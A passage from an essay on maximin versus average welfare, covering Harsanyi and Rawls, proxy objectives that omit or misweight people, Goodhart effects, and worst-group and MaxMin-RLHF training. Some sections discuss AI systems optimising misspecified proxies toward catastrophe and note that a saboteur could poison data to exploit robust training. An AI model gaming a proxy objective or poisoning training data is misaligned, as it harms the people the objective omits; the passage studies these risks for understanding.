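Harsanyi and Rawls also disagreed about how to justify a rule for society. Both imagined people choosing a society's institutions without knowing who they would be in it, which Rawls called choosing behind a veil of ignorance. Harsanyi assumed that these people would think themselves equally likely to be anyone and would maximise their expected welfare, so they would choose the institutions with the highest average welfare. He took Rawls to assume that they would judge each option by its worst possible result.

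Harsanyi considered that irrational. A New Yorker who followed the maximin rule would take a tedious job at home rather than fly to an excellent one in Chicago, however unlikely a plane crash was. Rawls objected to using probabilities behind the veil without evidence for them. Harsanyi replied that people who follow maximin act as if they were certain, or nearly certain, of the worst result. Among the ten people, someone who maximised expected welfare would prefer the maximin division to an equal split only if she thought her chance of being the tenth person was above 92 per cent, when it is 10 per cent.

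The story about the plane may not be an objection to maximin as a standard of fairness. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) insisted that this standard and maximin as a rule for choices under uncertainty are "two very different things", and said that his reasons for the first were completely independent of the second. The antibiotic example is still an objection to the standard of fairness, because it involves no uncertainty.

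Harsanyi also objected that maximin can forbid saving for future generations. Suppose the present generation has a welfare of 10 and the next will have 12 thanks to better technology. If the present generation gives up 2, the next gains 6. Saving raises the average from 11 to 13 but lowers the minimum from 10 to 8, so maximin forbids it. Rawls avoided this result by assuming that people behind the veil care about their descendants, which Harsanyi considered ad hoc. Harsanyi granted that utilitarianism, as usually interpreted, can demand too much saving. In 1928 Frank Ramsey showed that it can require a country to save more than half of its income. Harsanyi thought the figure would be much lower with a more realistic estimate of how much later generations would benefit.

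### Maximin as a practical proxy

Harsanyi opposed maximin as a moral principle, but he thought that in most situations it would lead to much the same policies as utilitarianism. Arrow also expected the practical consequences to be similar, and he saw no sharp difference between Rawls's position and a version of utilitarianism that avoids exact measurements of welfare. According to Harsanyi, Arrow thought maximin would be unacceptable in a world where the consequences really differed. Harsanyi's only disagreement was that he thought they did differ in our world in some important cases.

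In the postscript Harsanyi goes further and accepts maximin as an "admissible approximation" for a utilitarian in many practical cases. His main example is income tax. Maximin requires no detailed comparisons of different people's gains and doesn't depend on exactly how welfare rises with money. If a study based on maximin finds that the best top rate of tax is 50 per cent, he says, a utilitarian can conclude that the rate should be no higher than that, and presumably a little lower. This is a practical case of Armstrong's example, in which someone who cares about average welfare uses the minimum as a proxy.

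With income tax, helping the worst-off tends to raise the average too, because they usually gain most from an extra dollar. With the antibiotic and the ten people, however, the worst-off person gains least. A council that wants to use the minimum as a proxy for the average should therefore check how much the worst-off person would gain from each additional unit, since her gains may shrink as she receives more.

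## Proxies that leave people out or weigh them wrongly

A council that maximises average or minimum welfare can harm people even if it knows everyone's welfare and counts everyone correctly. When it relies on a real proxy, it often does neither. A survey may miss people, as the telephone survey missed the first villager, or a score may cover everyone but give some people's gains too little weight. Even a score without these faults is based on measurements that contain errors.

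### When the proxy omits someone

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model an AI system that optimises an incomplete list of the things its designer cares about. In their example, the designer of a content recommender cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only two of the four. Whichever two it includes, true utility eventually falls below its starting level.

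Neth points out that the features in this model could also be the welfare levels of different people. On that reading, the model makes these assumptions:

- Each outcome has a cost, which rises continuously with anyone's welfare. An outcome is feasible if its cost is within a fixed limit.
- Each person has a floor, the lowest level their welfare can reach.
- The proxy rises whenever a counted person's welfare rises. Omitted people's welfare makes no difference to it.
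- The optimiser moves through feasible outcomes towards the highest value of the proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimiser settles on an outcome, everyone the proxy omits is at their floor. If an omitted person were above her floor, the council could lower her welfare slightly, which would reduce the cost without changing the proxy. It could then spend the saving on a counted person, keeping the gain small enough to stay within the limit. This would raise the proxy, so the original outcome couldn't have maximised it.

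The proxy doesn't have to reward harm to the omitted person. It is enough that her welfare uses resources that could benefit someone else.

It also makes little difference how the council weighs the people it does count. The theorem requires a proxy that rises with each counted person's welfare. The minimum doesn't always do this, but a similar proof works because the council can raise the minimum by dividing the savings among all the counted people. So a council that maximises the minimum among the people on its register will push anyone missing from the register down to their floor.

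The most doubtful assumption is that making anyone worse off always frees something useful. A town that pipes the same clean water to every house saves nothing by making one household's water dirty. If the omitted person is a worker, harming her health may also harm her employer. Links like these keep average and minimum welfare moving together in ordinary conditions, and they would keep an omitted person above her floor too. The theorem applies once an optimiser has found a way round them, for example by replacing the worker with a machine.

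### Two people, one of whom is measured

Neth gives an example with two features, x and y. We can treat them as the welfare of two people, of whom the council measures only the first. An outcome is feasible if

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, with x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0

This would be the result if the two shared an income of 20, each person's welfare was the base-2 logarithm of their income, and nobody's income could fall below 1. An equal split gives each person a welfare of log₂ 10, or about 3.32, which is both the highest possible average and the highest possible minimum.

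Suppose both start at 3. They use 16 of the 20 units of income, so the optimiser can begin by giving the remaining 4 to the first person.

| Stage | First person | Second person (minimum) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Unused income spent | 3.58 | 3.00 | 3.29 |
| Further optimisation | 4.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Further optimisation | 4.17 | 1.00 | 2.58 |
| Highest value of the proxy | 4.25 | 0.00 | 2.12 |

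At first the average rises and nobody loses. After that, the first person gains less and less from each unit of welfare the second person loses. In the last step the second person loses 1 and the first gains only 0.08. (The model doesn't fix the route, so an optimiser could also lower the second person's welfare from the start.)

If both people start at 2 instead, the optimiser reaches the same outcome. The average rises from 2 to 2.12, so a council that compared only the averages would call this a small success, but the minimum falls from 2 to 0.

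The size of the population matters even more than the starting point. Suppose the council divides an income of 10 per person among n people, everyone starts at 3, and the proxy omits one person. The council then gives everyone else the same amount, whether it maximises their average or their minimum welfare.

| Number of people | Highest possible average | Average after optimising | Minimum after optimising |
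|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.32 | 2.12 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.32 | 2.89 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 3.11 | 0 |
| 100 | 3.32 | 3.30 | 0 |

The omitted person always ends at 0, but with seven or more people, average welfare still ends above its starting level of 3. With a hundred people, the average comes within about 0.02 of the best possible, so leaving someone out barely affects it.

This affects how much a council should spend on finding people its data have missed. Neth defines the "ideal proxy loss" as the true utility lost by maximising the proxy instead of the true objective. Measuring the true objective is worthwhile if it costs no more than this loss. With a hundred people, the loss is 0.02 if the true objective is the average, so finding the missing person is worth about 2 units of welfare in total. If the true objective is the minimum, the loss is 3.32, and the council should be willing to spend almost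 anything to find her.

### When omission makes things worse overall

The theorem establishes where the omitted people end up, but not whether the outcome as a whole is worse. To address this, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition that Neth calls Compactness. For any level of the true objective, the set of outcomes that reach that level and stay within the cost limit, whether or not they respect the floors, must be closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must either break the cost limit or bring the true objective below that level.

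They prove that Compactness holds exactly when leaving someone out can do unlimited damage. For any level of the true objective, however low, and any omitted person, there is some floor low enough that optimising the proxy leaves the true objective at or below that level.

Neth's example satisfies Compactness when the true objective is the average. The first person's welfare can't exceed log₂ 20, or about 4.32, so their gains can't make up for unlimited losses to the second person. The average ends at 2.12 with a floor of 0, −0.34 with a floor of −5, and −2.84 with a floor of −10.

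If the limit is instead x + y ≤ 8, welfare moves between the two people at a constant rate, and Compactness fails. Starting from 3 each, the optimiser raises the first person to 8 and lowers the second to 0. The average rises from 3 to 4, and it would still be 4 if the floor were lower. So if the true objective is the average, Compactness determines whether there is any limit to the damage. If it is the minimum, the condition isn't needed, because the minimum can't be higher than the omitted person's floor.

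Neth's first of two objections to Compactness is that it is too weak, because it guarantees harm only if the lower bound is low enough. His example satisfies Compactness, yet the average still rises when both people start at 2. Neth writes that "the lower bound rescues us", but this is true only of the average, since the second person is at that lower bound.

He also argues that Compactness is too strong, because it rules out any true objective with a lower bound. If we replace x + y by 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), the ranking of outcomes stays the same and so does the optimiser's behaviour. But the new score never falls below 0, so Compactness fails. It would be odd for the danger of a proxy to depend on which numbers we use to represent the same ranking.

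Neth proposes two replacements:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible outcome that maximises the true objective, at least one omitted person is above their floor.
- *Actual Balance*: some omitted person is above their floor today, and every feasible outcome that puts that person at their floor is worse than today's.

Maximising the proxy can't give the best outcome if Minimal Balance holds, and it leaves things worse than doing nothing if Actual Balance holds. Neither condition depends on the units of the true objective, since Actual Balance requires only a ranking of outcomes and Minimal Balance requires only the set of best outcomes.

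Whether they hold depends on whether the true objective is the average or the minimum. The last row of the table uses the earlier example in which two people share 10 units. The first person gets a welfare of 2x from x units, and the second gets a welfare of x. They start with equal shares, and the proxy omits the second person.

| Case | Average: Minimal Balance | Average: Actual Balance | Minimum: both conditions |
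|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, both at 3 | holds | holds | hold |
| Two people, both at 2 | holds | fails | hold |
| A hundred people, all at 3 | holds | fails | hold |
| Welfare of 2x and x | fails | fails | hold |

In the last case, optimising the proxy leads the council to give everything to the first person. This maximises average welfare but makes minimum welfare as low as possible.

Neth defends Minimal Balance by comparing the features to people bargaining over fixed resources, where a good bargain would leave something for those without a representative. When the features are people, this is a moral claim, and someone who cares only about the average can reject it. In the last case, any inequality aversion α above 0 makes the claim true, because the weight on a small gain, u^(−α), grows without limit as a person's welfare u approaches 0.

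For minimum welfare, Actual Balance holds whenever the floor of someone the proxy omits is below the current minimum. It can fail if somebody is already at the lowest floor, but only because the minimum can't go any lower.

### Stopping early

One remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to optimise the proxy while keeping every omitted feature constant. When both people start at 3, this stops the optimiser at the second row of the earlier table, with an average of 3.29 and a minimum of 3. They acknowledge that it is hard to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of features. For example, a council can't easily keep someone's welfare constant if it doesn't know she exists.

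Another option is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under certain conditions, this leads to the best outcome if the proxy always tracks the features that matter most and least for a given amount of resources, and the other features stay constant. Neth replies that people would have to measure every feature at some point, and that they use proxies because they can't.

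He prefers to stop optimising once things seem to be getting worse. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion about AI systems. Under the conditions they assume, a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed, misspecified objective tends to cause a catastrophe, while limiting its capabilities by the right amount produces valuable outcomes.

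Stopping early works well for two people, because the average falls noticeably from 3.29. With a hundred people, the average peaks at 3.322 and then falls only to 3.302 as the omitted person goes from 3 to 0. A council is unlikely to notice such a small change, so it would need some other sign that a person was in trouble.

### Counting everyone, but at the wrong rate

A proxy can include everyone and still trade people off badly. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study what they call tradeoff proxies, which rise with every feature in the true objective but may weigh those features differently.

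Their theorem applies to bounded feasible sets. In the limit of strong optimisation, some tradeoff proxy drives the true objective to a given level or below if and only if an outcome on the Pareto frontier scores that low. The worst outcome on the frontier therefore limits the harm.

Half of the proof is simple, because every tradeoff proxy leads to an outcome on the frontier for the same reason the average does. For the other half, Cross and colleagues show how to take any outcome on the frontier and construct a tradeoff proxy that has its only maximum there.

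In the village with the port and the clinic, all three options are on the frontier. The present average, 5, is the lowest of the three, so optimising a proxy that counts all five villagers cannot lower the average. But it can lead to the port, which has the lowest minimum, 1. This happens when the proxy is the average itself.

Neth's two-person example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose the proxy is wx + y, which gives the first person's welfare w times the weight of the second's. The optimiser stops when a little more income would raise the proxy equally whoever received it, which happens when the first person has w times the second's income.

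| Weight on the first person (w) | First person | Second person (minimum) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 9 | 4.17 | 1.00 | 2.58 |
| 19 or more | 4.25 | 0.00 | 2.12 |

At a weight of 19, the second person might as well be left out of the proxy. Such a weight is plausible. If welfare is the logarithm of income, a proxy that adds up incomes weights a small welfare gain for someone on $38 a day 19 times as heavily as an equal gain for someone on $2.

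Small errors in the weights lower the minimum much more than the average. A weight of 1.1 instead of 1 lowers the average by about 0.05 per cent and the minimum by about 2 per cent. The average peaks when the weights are equal, and its curve is nearly flat there. The minimum has a corner at that point, because any move away from equality makes one of the two people worse off.

In this example, the theorem's limit keeps the average from falling below 2.12, although an average of 0 is feasible. It doesn't protect the minimum, because the frontier includes outcomes where somebody is at 0. In a large population, it does little to protect the average either. If a hundred people share an income of 1,000, the worst outcome on the frontier puts one person at 9.8 and everyone else at 0, for an average of about 0.1. Counting everyone with very bad weights can therefore be far worse for the average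 than omitting one person.

The theorem assumes that the true objective rises whenever anyone's welfare rises. The average does, but the minimum doesn't, because it ignores gains to anyone who isn't worst off. To apply the theorem as stated, we can replace the minimum with a smooth approximation:

−(1/k) × log(e^(−ku₁) + … + e^(−kuₙ))

This approximation to the minimum increases with each person's welfare. It is never above the true minimum and is at most (log n)/k below it, or about 0.02 with 8 billion people and k = 1,000. The approximation may not be necessary, since the proof seems to use only the continuity of the true objective, and the minimum is continuous.

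Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that harmful proxies exist, not that anyone is likely to choose one. The same caution applies to another of their results, about proxies that agree closely with the true objective almost everywhere. However strict the test of agreement, some proxy passes it and still leads to the worst possible outcome. They construct one by adding a very narrow spike to the true objective at its worst point. Measurement errors can have the same effect as this contrived-looking spike, making a terrible outcome look like the best one.

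### Noise in the measured minimum

Suppose a hundred people all have a true welfare of 5, and a survey measures each person's welfare with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The errors largely cancel in the average, which will typically be within about 0.1 of the true value. The lowest reading will be about 2.5, because it comes from the person with the largest downward error.

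This is an instance of the regressional kind of Goodhart's law. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives a similar bias, the "optimizer's curse", from Jensen's inequality. The inequality also applies here because the minimum is a concave function, so the expected minimum of the readings is at most the minimum of the true levels.

The bias grows with the number of readings. With 10,000 people whose welfare is 5, the lowest reading would be about 1.1. If a council compares two districts by their lowest reading, the larger district will tend to look worse even when everyone in both is equally well off.

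The noise also makes it harder to identify the person who is worst off. Suppose one person is at 3 and the other 99 are at 5. Her reading is the lowest only about 32 per cent of the time, and in a population of 10,000 that falls to about 4 per cent. A council that always helps the person with the lowest reading would therefore usually help someone else. Measuring everyone four times and averaging the results would halve the errors and, in the population of a hundred, raise her chance of having the lowest reading to about 91 per cent.

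Income surveys have the same problem. Brewer, Etheridge and O'Dea (2017), in *Why Are Households That Report the Lowest Incomes So Well-Off?*, studied three decades of British data. Households reporting the lowest incomes typically spent about £400 a week, the same as the median household. Some could have been living temporarily on savings or credit, but even in the most generous version of the researchers' model, this explained only about 60 per cent of the pattern. They conclude that under-reported income plays the major role. Households with very low spending, by contrast, did seem to have low incomes.

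Meyer, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Income Data and Extreme Poverty*, linked American surveys to tax and benefit records. More than 90 per cent of the households that appeared to be in extreme poverty, living on less than $2 per person a day, were reclassified once the researchers corrected the reported incomes and included non-cash benefits and substantial assets. In an earlier version (2019), they attributed nearly 80 per cent of the misclassifications to errors or omissions in reported cash income. But the households that only non-cash benefits had kept out of extreme poverty appeared to be among the most deprived in the country.

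Ravallion's weighted average reduces the effect of such errors, but it also means that one person's disaster barely changes the estimate. A council could instead use the survey to list people with low readings and then check on each of them.

### Errors with heavy tails

So far the errors have been normally distributed, which makes very large ones extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the effect of optimising a proxy depends heavily on how rare large errors are. They write the proxy as the goal plus an error, and study what happens to the goal among options whose proxy scores exceed a threshold, as that threshold rises.

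If the goal and the error are independent and both normal, the expected value of the goal keeps rising as selection becomes stricter. If the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law, so that enormous errors are rare but not negligible, the expected value rises at first and then falls back to that of a random choice, because the highest scores are by then almost entirely error. A suggested rough guide for heavy-tailed errors is that selecting more strictly than the top 49 per cent of options can be counterproductive when the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9. Even with a correlation of 0.99, the figure is 14 per cent. This is much less encouraging than the earlier calculation for a correlation of 0.9, which assumed a normal distribution.

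The result can be even worse if the size of the error depends on the goal. Suppose people under brutal governments are afraid to complain, so surveys there sometimes give far too favourable results, while surveys in free countries are never far wrong. The very highest scores would then come mostly from brutal governments.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case of this kind in which the expected goal falls to minus infinity as the threshold rises. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heavier when the goal is worse. Ignoring constants, the chance of an error above x falls as x^(−4) when the goal is 0, and as x^(−3.1) when the goal is −9. Options at −9 are about 8,000 times rarer than options at 0, but they are more common among scores above roughly 22,000. The example proves that optimisation can make the goal arbitrarily bad, but fewer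 than one option in 10^14 scores that high, so a council choosing among a few thousand policies would never reach such scores.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* gives a more detailed account of errors that depend on the goal. If the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, their dependence does little harm, and the expected goal still grows without limit as the proxy increases. For example, if the goal has a variance of 1 and the error 0.25, each extra unit of the proxy raises the expected goal by about 0.8 units when the two are uncorrelated, and by about 0.71 when their covariance is 0.25.

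The paper also has an example with a heavy-tailed error in which large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. As the threshold rises, the expected value of the goal falls towards its minimum of 0. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. Doubling the threshold cuts the expected value to about a quarter with a shape parameter of 3, and to about an eighth with a parameter of 4, where the tail is lighter.

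These results apply whether the goal is the average or the minimum, but single errors affect the two differently. If a clerk records the first villager's welfare with the port as 1,000 instead of 1, the measured average rises from 7 to 206.8, but the measured minimum rises only from 1 to 5, because the second villager's reading is 5. An error in the other direction distorts the minimum more. Recording the first villager's welfare with the clinic as 0 instead of 4 lowers the measured average from 5.4 to 4.6 and the measured minimum from 4 to 0.

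If the errors are independent, one absurdly high reading is therefore unlikely to distort the minimum much. But a common cause, such as fear of the government, could inflate every reading at once, which would raise the minimum too.

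## When the make-up of the population changes

In the examples so far, the same people are present before and after a decision. Real populations change as people are born, die, move away or stop using a service. Average welfare can then change even if nobody's own welfare does, because the average depends on how many people are at each level of welfare.

The average is a weighted sum in which each person has a weight of 1/n. If people as badly off as the worst-off villager move in, her level of welfare gets more weight, and it gets less if such people leave. Because the weights change as people come and go, it matters who or what controls that movement.

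### An opponent who sets the weights

Imagine an opponent who wants the weighted average to be as low as possible. The opponent may choose any weights q₁ to qₙ that add up to 1, as long as none is negative. Everyone has at least the minimum m, so

q₁u₁ + … + qₙuₙ ≥ q₁m + … + qₙm = m

The opponent can reach m by giving the worst-off person all the weight, so the worst reweighted average equals the minimum. A council that maximises the minimum therefore protects the average against every possible shift in the mix of people. Even someone who cares only about the average might choose maximin for this reason if they had no idea who would make up the future population.

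Maximin gives up a lot of average welfare to protect against shifts that are very unlikely. In the example of ten people sharing 100 units of a resource, it in effect divides the resource as if about 92 per cent of people had the tenth person's illness.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that, for AI systems that affect many people, keeping everyone's welfare above a floor amounts to maximising a weighted average of their welfare, with extra weight on those who would otherwise fall below the floor.

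### The average of the worst-off fraction

A less pessimistic council could limit the opponent by capping each person's weight at 1/(βn), where β is a fraction between 1/n and 1. The opponent then gives this maximum weight to the worst-off person, the second-worst-off, and so on until the weights add up to 1. The result is the average welfare of the worst-off fraction β of the population. If nine people have a welfare of 10 and one has a welfare of 1, the figures are as follows.

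| Worst-off fraction (β) | Largest weight allowed | Worst reweighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.1 | 9.1 |
| Half | 0.2 | 8.2 |
| A fifth | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| A tenth | 1 | 1 |

This measure ranges from the average to the minimum. Financial analysts call the same calculation "expected shortfall" and use it to estimate the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases.

The measure protects any group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, even if the council doesn't know about it. Such a group can't have a lower average than the worst-off tenth, so if the worst-off tenth average 7, the group averages at least 7.

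It also depends less on any one person's figures. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* studies differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect a result. The paper starts with the sum of welfare partly because the minimum can depend entirely on one person. The average of the worst-off tenth is much steadier in a large population, but for the same reason it may barely fall when one person is miserable. If 9,999 people are at 10 and one is at 1, the worst-off tenth average 9.991.

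Another way to limit the opponent is to restrict how uneven the weights can be overall. One measure of unevenness is r = n(q₁² + … + qₙ²) − 1, which is 0 for equal weights and n − 1 if one person has all the weight. For a population with average A and standard deviation s, the reweighted average can't fall below A − s√r. With r = n − 1, this is Samuelson's inequality. In the population of ten, A is 9.1 and s is 2.7, so the limit is 6.4 when r is 1, or 1 when r is 9, and the opponent can reach it in both cases.

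### Users who leave

Machine-learning researchers use these ideas to train models that work for everyone. They usually work with losses, which measure how badly a model does, so the highest loss corresponds to the minimum welfare. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues studied services whose users leave when the service works badly for them. A speech recogniser, for example, might work badly for people with an uncommon accent.

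Suppose two groups each supply 1,000 new users a month. The service makes errors 20 per cent of the time for the first group and 50 per cent for the second, and each month a group loses a share of its users equal to its error rate. The groups settle at 5,000 and 2,000 users. The average error rate among current users is about 29 per cent, but it would be 35 per cent if the groups were the same size. Even if the service made errors every time for the second group, the average would be only 33 per cent, because those users would leave within a month.

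Retraining the service on its remaining users can make matters worse. Hashimoto and colleagues give an example that amounts to choosing one setting for everybody. One group wants the setting at −1, the other wants it at 1, and each user's loss is the distance between the chosen setting and the one they want. If the groups are the same size, every setting between −1 and 1 gives the same average loss. If one group has even one more user, the setting with the lowest average loss is the one that group wants. The other group then gets the worst service and leaves faster, which makes the imbalance permanent. Minimising the higher of the two groups' losses would keep the setting at 0.

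One proposal is to minimise the highest average loss that any reweighting of users can produce, within a limit on how uneven the weights can be. The developer needs to know only a lower bound on the smallest group's share of users. If the limit allows all the weight to fall on a group of that size, no group's average loss can exceed this maximum, even if nobody knows which users belong to which group.

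In a simulation, two groups started equal in size, and a single classifier could serve both well. Under ordinary training, random fluctuations upset the balance between the groups, and in most runs one group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. Under the new method, it stayed at about 80 per cent.

The researchers also tested autocomplete systems trained on 366,361 tweets in African-American and Standard American English. They paid 1,000 online workers to retype tweets using one of ten systems. For African-American English, the new method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale and the share of people willing to keep using the system from 70% to 85%. The figures for Standard American English fell only slightly. However, the workers did not necessarily speak the dialect they were typing, and the researchers used a simulation to estimate what would happen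 as users left.

The method gives the most weight to the examples with the highest losses, whether those losses are real or mistaken. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that this is the opposite of how statisticians usually treat outliers. A saboteur could exploit it by submitting false data that seemed to come from a badly served minority.

### Training for the worst group

If developers know which groups matter, they can minimise the highest group loss directly. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues note in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) that this guards against any change in the groups' proportions. The proof is the one above, with groups in place of people.

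The first test was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Most of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a model could do well on average by looking at the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs showed a waterbird on land. The second test was to recognise blond hair, and few of the examples were blond men. The third was to judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. The table gives the percentage of new examples that each model classified correctly, first on average and then for the worst group.

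| Test | Ordinary training | Worst-group training | Worst-group training, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.3 / 60.0 | 97.4 / 76.9 | 93.2 / 86.0 |
| Hair colour | 94.8 / 41.1 | 94.7 / 41.1 | 91.8 / 88.3 |
| Sentence pairs | 82.5 / 65.7 | 82.0 / 66.4 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

Changing the objective alone made little difference in two of the three tests. The networks were large enough to fit almost every training example, including those in the rare groups, so the average and the worst group were both near their upper limit, with nothing left to trade off. The gap between them appeared only on new examples. When training was stopped early to prevent a perfect fit, changing the objective raised the worst group's score by between 12 and 47 percentage points compared with ordinary training, and lowered the average by between 1 and 4.

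These networks were much smaller than today's, but researchers still use the method as a benchmark. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) finds that its effect on the majority varies. On one artificial dataset, the method correctly classified about half of a minority that the original model had almost entirely misclassified, but accuracy fell for the majority. On another, accuracy rose for the minority and stayed high for the majority. Developers may not need to know the true groups. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports an average worst-group accuracy of 72.6 per cent across five datasets with estimated groups, compared with 71.8 per cent for the older method with true groups.

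### Maximin training on human preferences

Developers often train chatbots on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to predict which they prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when two groups with different preferences share one reward model. They varied the ratio of majority to minority users in the training data and measured how often the reward model predicted each group's choices correctly. The last column below weights the two groups by their shares of the training users.

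| Majority to minority | Majority | Minority | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

At 10:1, the model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss would, yet the weighted average is slightly higher than at 1:1. The model's accuracy for the minority has fallen by 28 points, but the minority now counts for only one eleventh of the average.

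Chakraborty and colleagues' remedy is to sort users into groups by their choices, fit a separate reward model to each group, and train the chatbot to maximise the lowest group's reward (maximin). In three pairs of groups, the minority preferred the resulting chatbot to the original one 56 to 60 per cent of the time. After ordinary training with ten majority users for each minority user, the figure was 45 or 46 per cent. The majority also did slightly better with maximin. But the maximin chatbot learned from equal numbers of users in each group, so a fairer comparison is ordinary training with equal numbers, which gave 52 to 54 per cent for the minority. GPT-4 both simulated the users and judged the answers. The test used only 50 prompts, so maximin's remaining advantage could partly be chance.

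*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) later tested maximin training with minorities that really were small, using a language model that completed film reviews for two simulated groups. Maximin training gave the minority an average score of 0.673 when the minority supplied 20 per cent of the training data, and 0.590 when it supplied 1 per cent. Training on the groups' true preferences would have given it 0.808. Maximin closes the distribution gap because its objective ignores group size, but it leaves a measurement gap because a reward model trained only on a small group's data has few examples and makes large errors.

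Mukherjee and colleagues reduce those errors by using everybody's data to learn the features that the groups have in common. This raised the minority's score to 0.687 when its share was 1 per cent. In a second test, on mathematics problems, their method did better than the older method when the minority's share was 10 per cent or less, but worse at 15 and 20 per cent.

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) directly compares average utility with that of the worst-off tenth. In the setup, a developer can afford to ask people about only 20 per cent of the comparisons in a training set, and an AI system guesses the rest. Each simulated person's "utility" measures how accurately the resulting data represent their preferences. The researchers prove that maximising average utility can leave a group far short of what it needs, even when the budget could meet every group's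 needs.

In their experiments, however, the choice of objective had little effect. Raising inequality aversion from α = 0 to α = 6 raised the utility of the worst-off tenth by less than 0.3 percentage points. Choosing the questions well had a much larger effect. In one dataset, their method at α = 0 raised average utility from 85.5 per cent under random selection to 90.4 per cent, and the utility of the worst-off tenth from 81.8 to 87.5 per cent. Average and worst-off utility rose together, as they usually do in the ordinary range, although the proof shows that they need not.

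### The worst group and the worst-off person

These studies examine the worst group rather than the worst-off person. Chakraborty and colleagues were inspired by the principle of maximising the minimum utility of all individuals, but their objective uses group averages. A group's average can rise while its worst-off member loses, as with the incomes of the poorest fifth.

Protection for a group can also fail when the mix of people inside it changes. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) repeated the hair-colour test with blond men who all wore glasses, after training on photographs in which no blond men did. With Sagawa and colleagues' method, worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3 per cent in the original test to 59.8 per cent, while average accuracy barely changed, from 92.6 to 92.4 per cent. A method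 that also allows for changes within each group reached 72.1 per cent for the worst group.

Favouring a chosen group doesn't ensure that the worst-off benefit. When Ding and colleagues doubled the weight on a randomly chosen tenth of their simulated people, that tenth gained 9 to 10 percentage points, but average utility and the utility of the worst-off tenth both fell.

Researchers use groups mainly because they have too little data about each person. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), fitting a separate model to every user is infeasible, so personalisation methods represent each user as a mixture of shared components.

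Researchers can study individuals if they describe preferences simply enough. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* uses 15 features to describe the preferences of 2,387 people over chatbot answers. Maximising their average welfare left some of them worse off than if the system had picked answers at random, and so did a model of the usual training method. Guaranteeing each person a minimum level of welfare prevented this but lowered the average, and a higher minimum lowered it further. Most of the reduction came from protecting a small number of people.

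### When the optimiser decides who counts

So far only an opponent or chance has changed the mix of people, but the optimiser may be able to change it too. If nine people are at 10 and one is at 1, removing the person at 1 raises the average from 9.1 to 10, the minimum from 1 to 10, and the average of the worst-off fraction to 10, although nobody is better off. All these measures rise because they count only the people who remain.

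Removing someone with welfare u from a population of n with average welfare A changes the average by (A − u)/(n − 1), so it raises the average whenever that person is below it, however good their life is. In the original village, with levels of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, a council that kept removing everyone below the average would first remove the villagers at 2 and 4. The average would then be 6.3, so the council would remove those at 5 and 6, leaving only the villager at 8. Removing villagers to maximise the minimum would also leave only that villager.

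People can be removed without violence. A school could expel its weakest pupils, or a region could make life so unpleasant for poor people that they move away. The service that loses its badly served users benefits in the same way, even if nobody meant to drive them out.

### Average utilitarianism and its critics

Average utilitarianism ranks populations by their average welfare, even if they differ in size. Total utilitarianism ranks them by the sum, which gives the same ranking when the population is fixed. A commenter on Phil Goetz's post *Average utilitarianism must be correct?* points out that when the population can change, average utilitarianism can favour killing people who are happy but less happy than most, while total utilitarianism can favour increasing the population until everyone is close to starvation.

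The post quotes two objections from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both of which go back to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The first is that, judged by average welfare, a single person with a slightly better life would be an improvement on any population with very good lives. Goetz asks whether we should really prefer one person at welfare 11 to a million people at 10. Harsanyi's argument from ignorance of one's place seems to support the single person, because anyone certain to exist in either world would expect to be better off in the one-person world.

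The second objection is that average utilitarianism implies it can be better to create terrible lives. Suppose only one person exists and lives in constant torture, with a welfare of −100. Adding a million people who are tortured slightly less, at −99, raises the average to almost −99.

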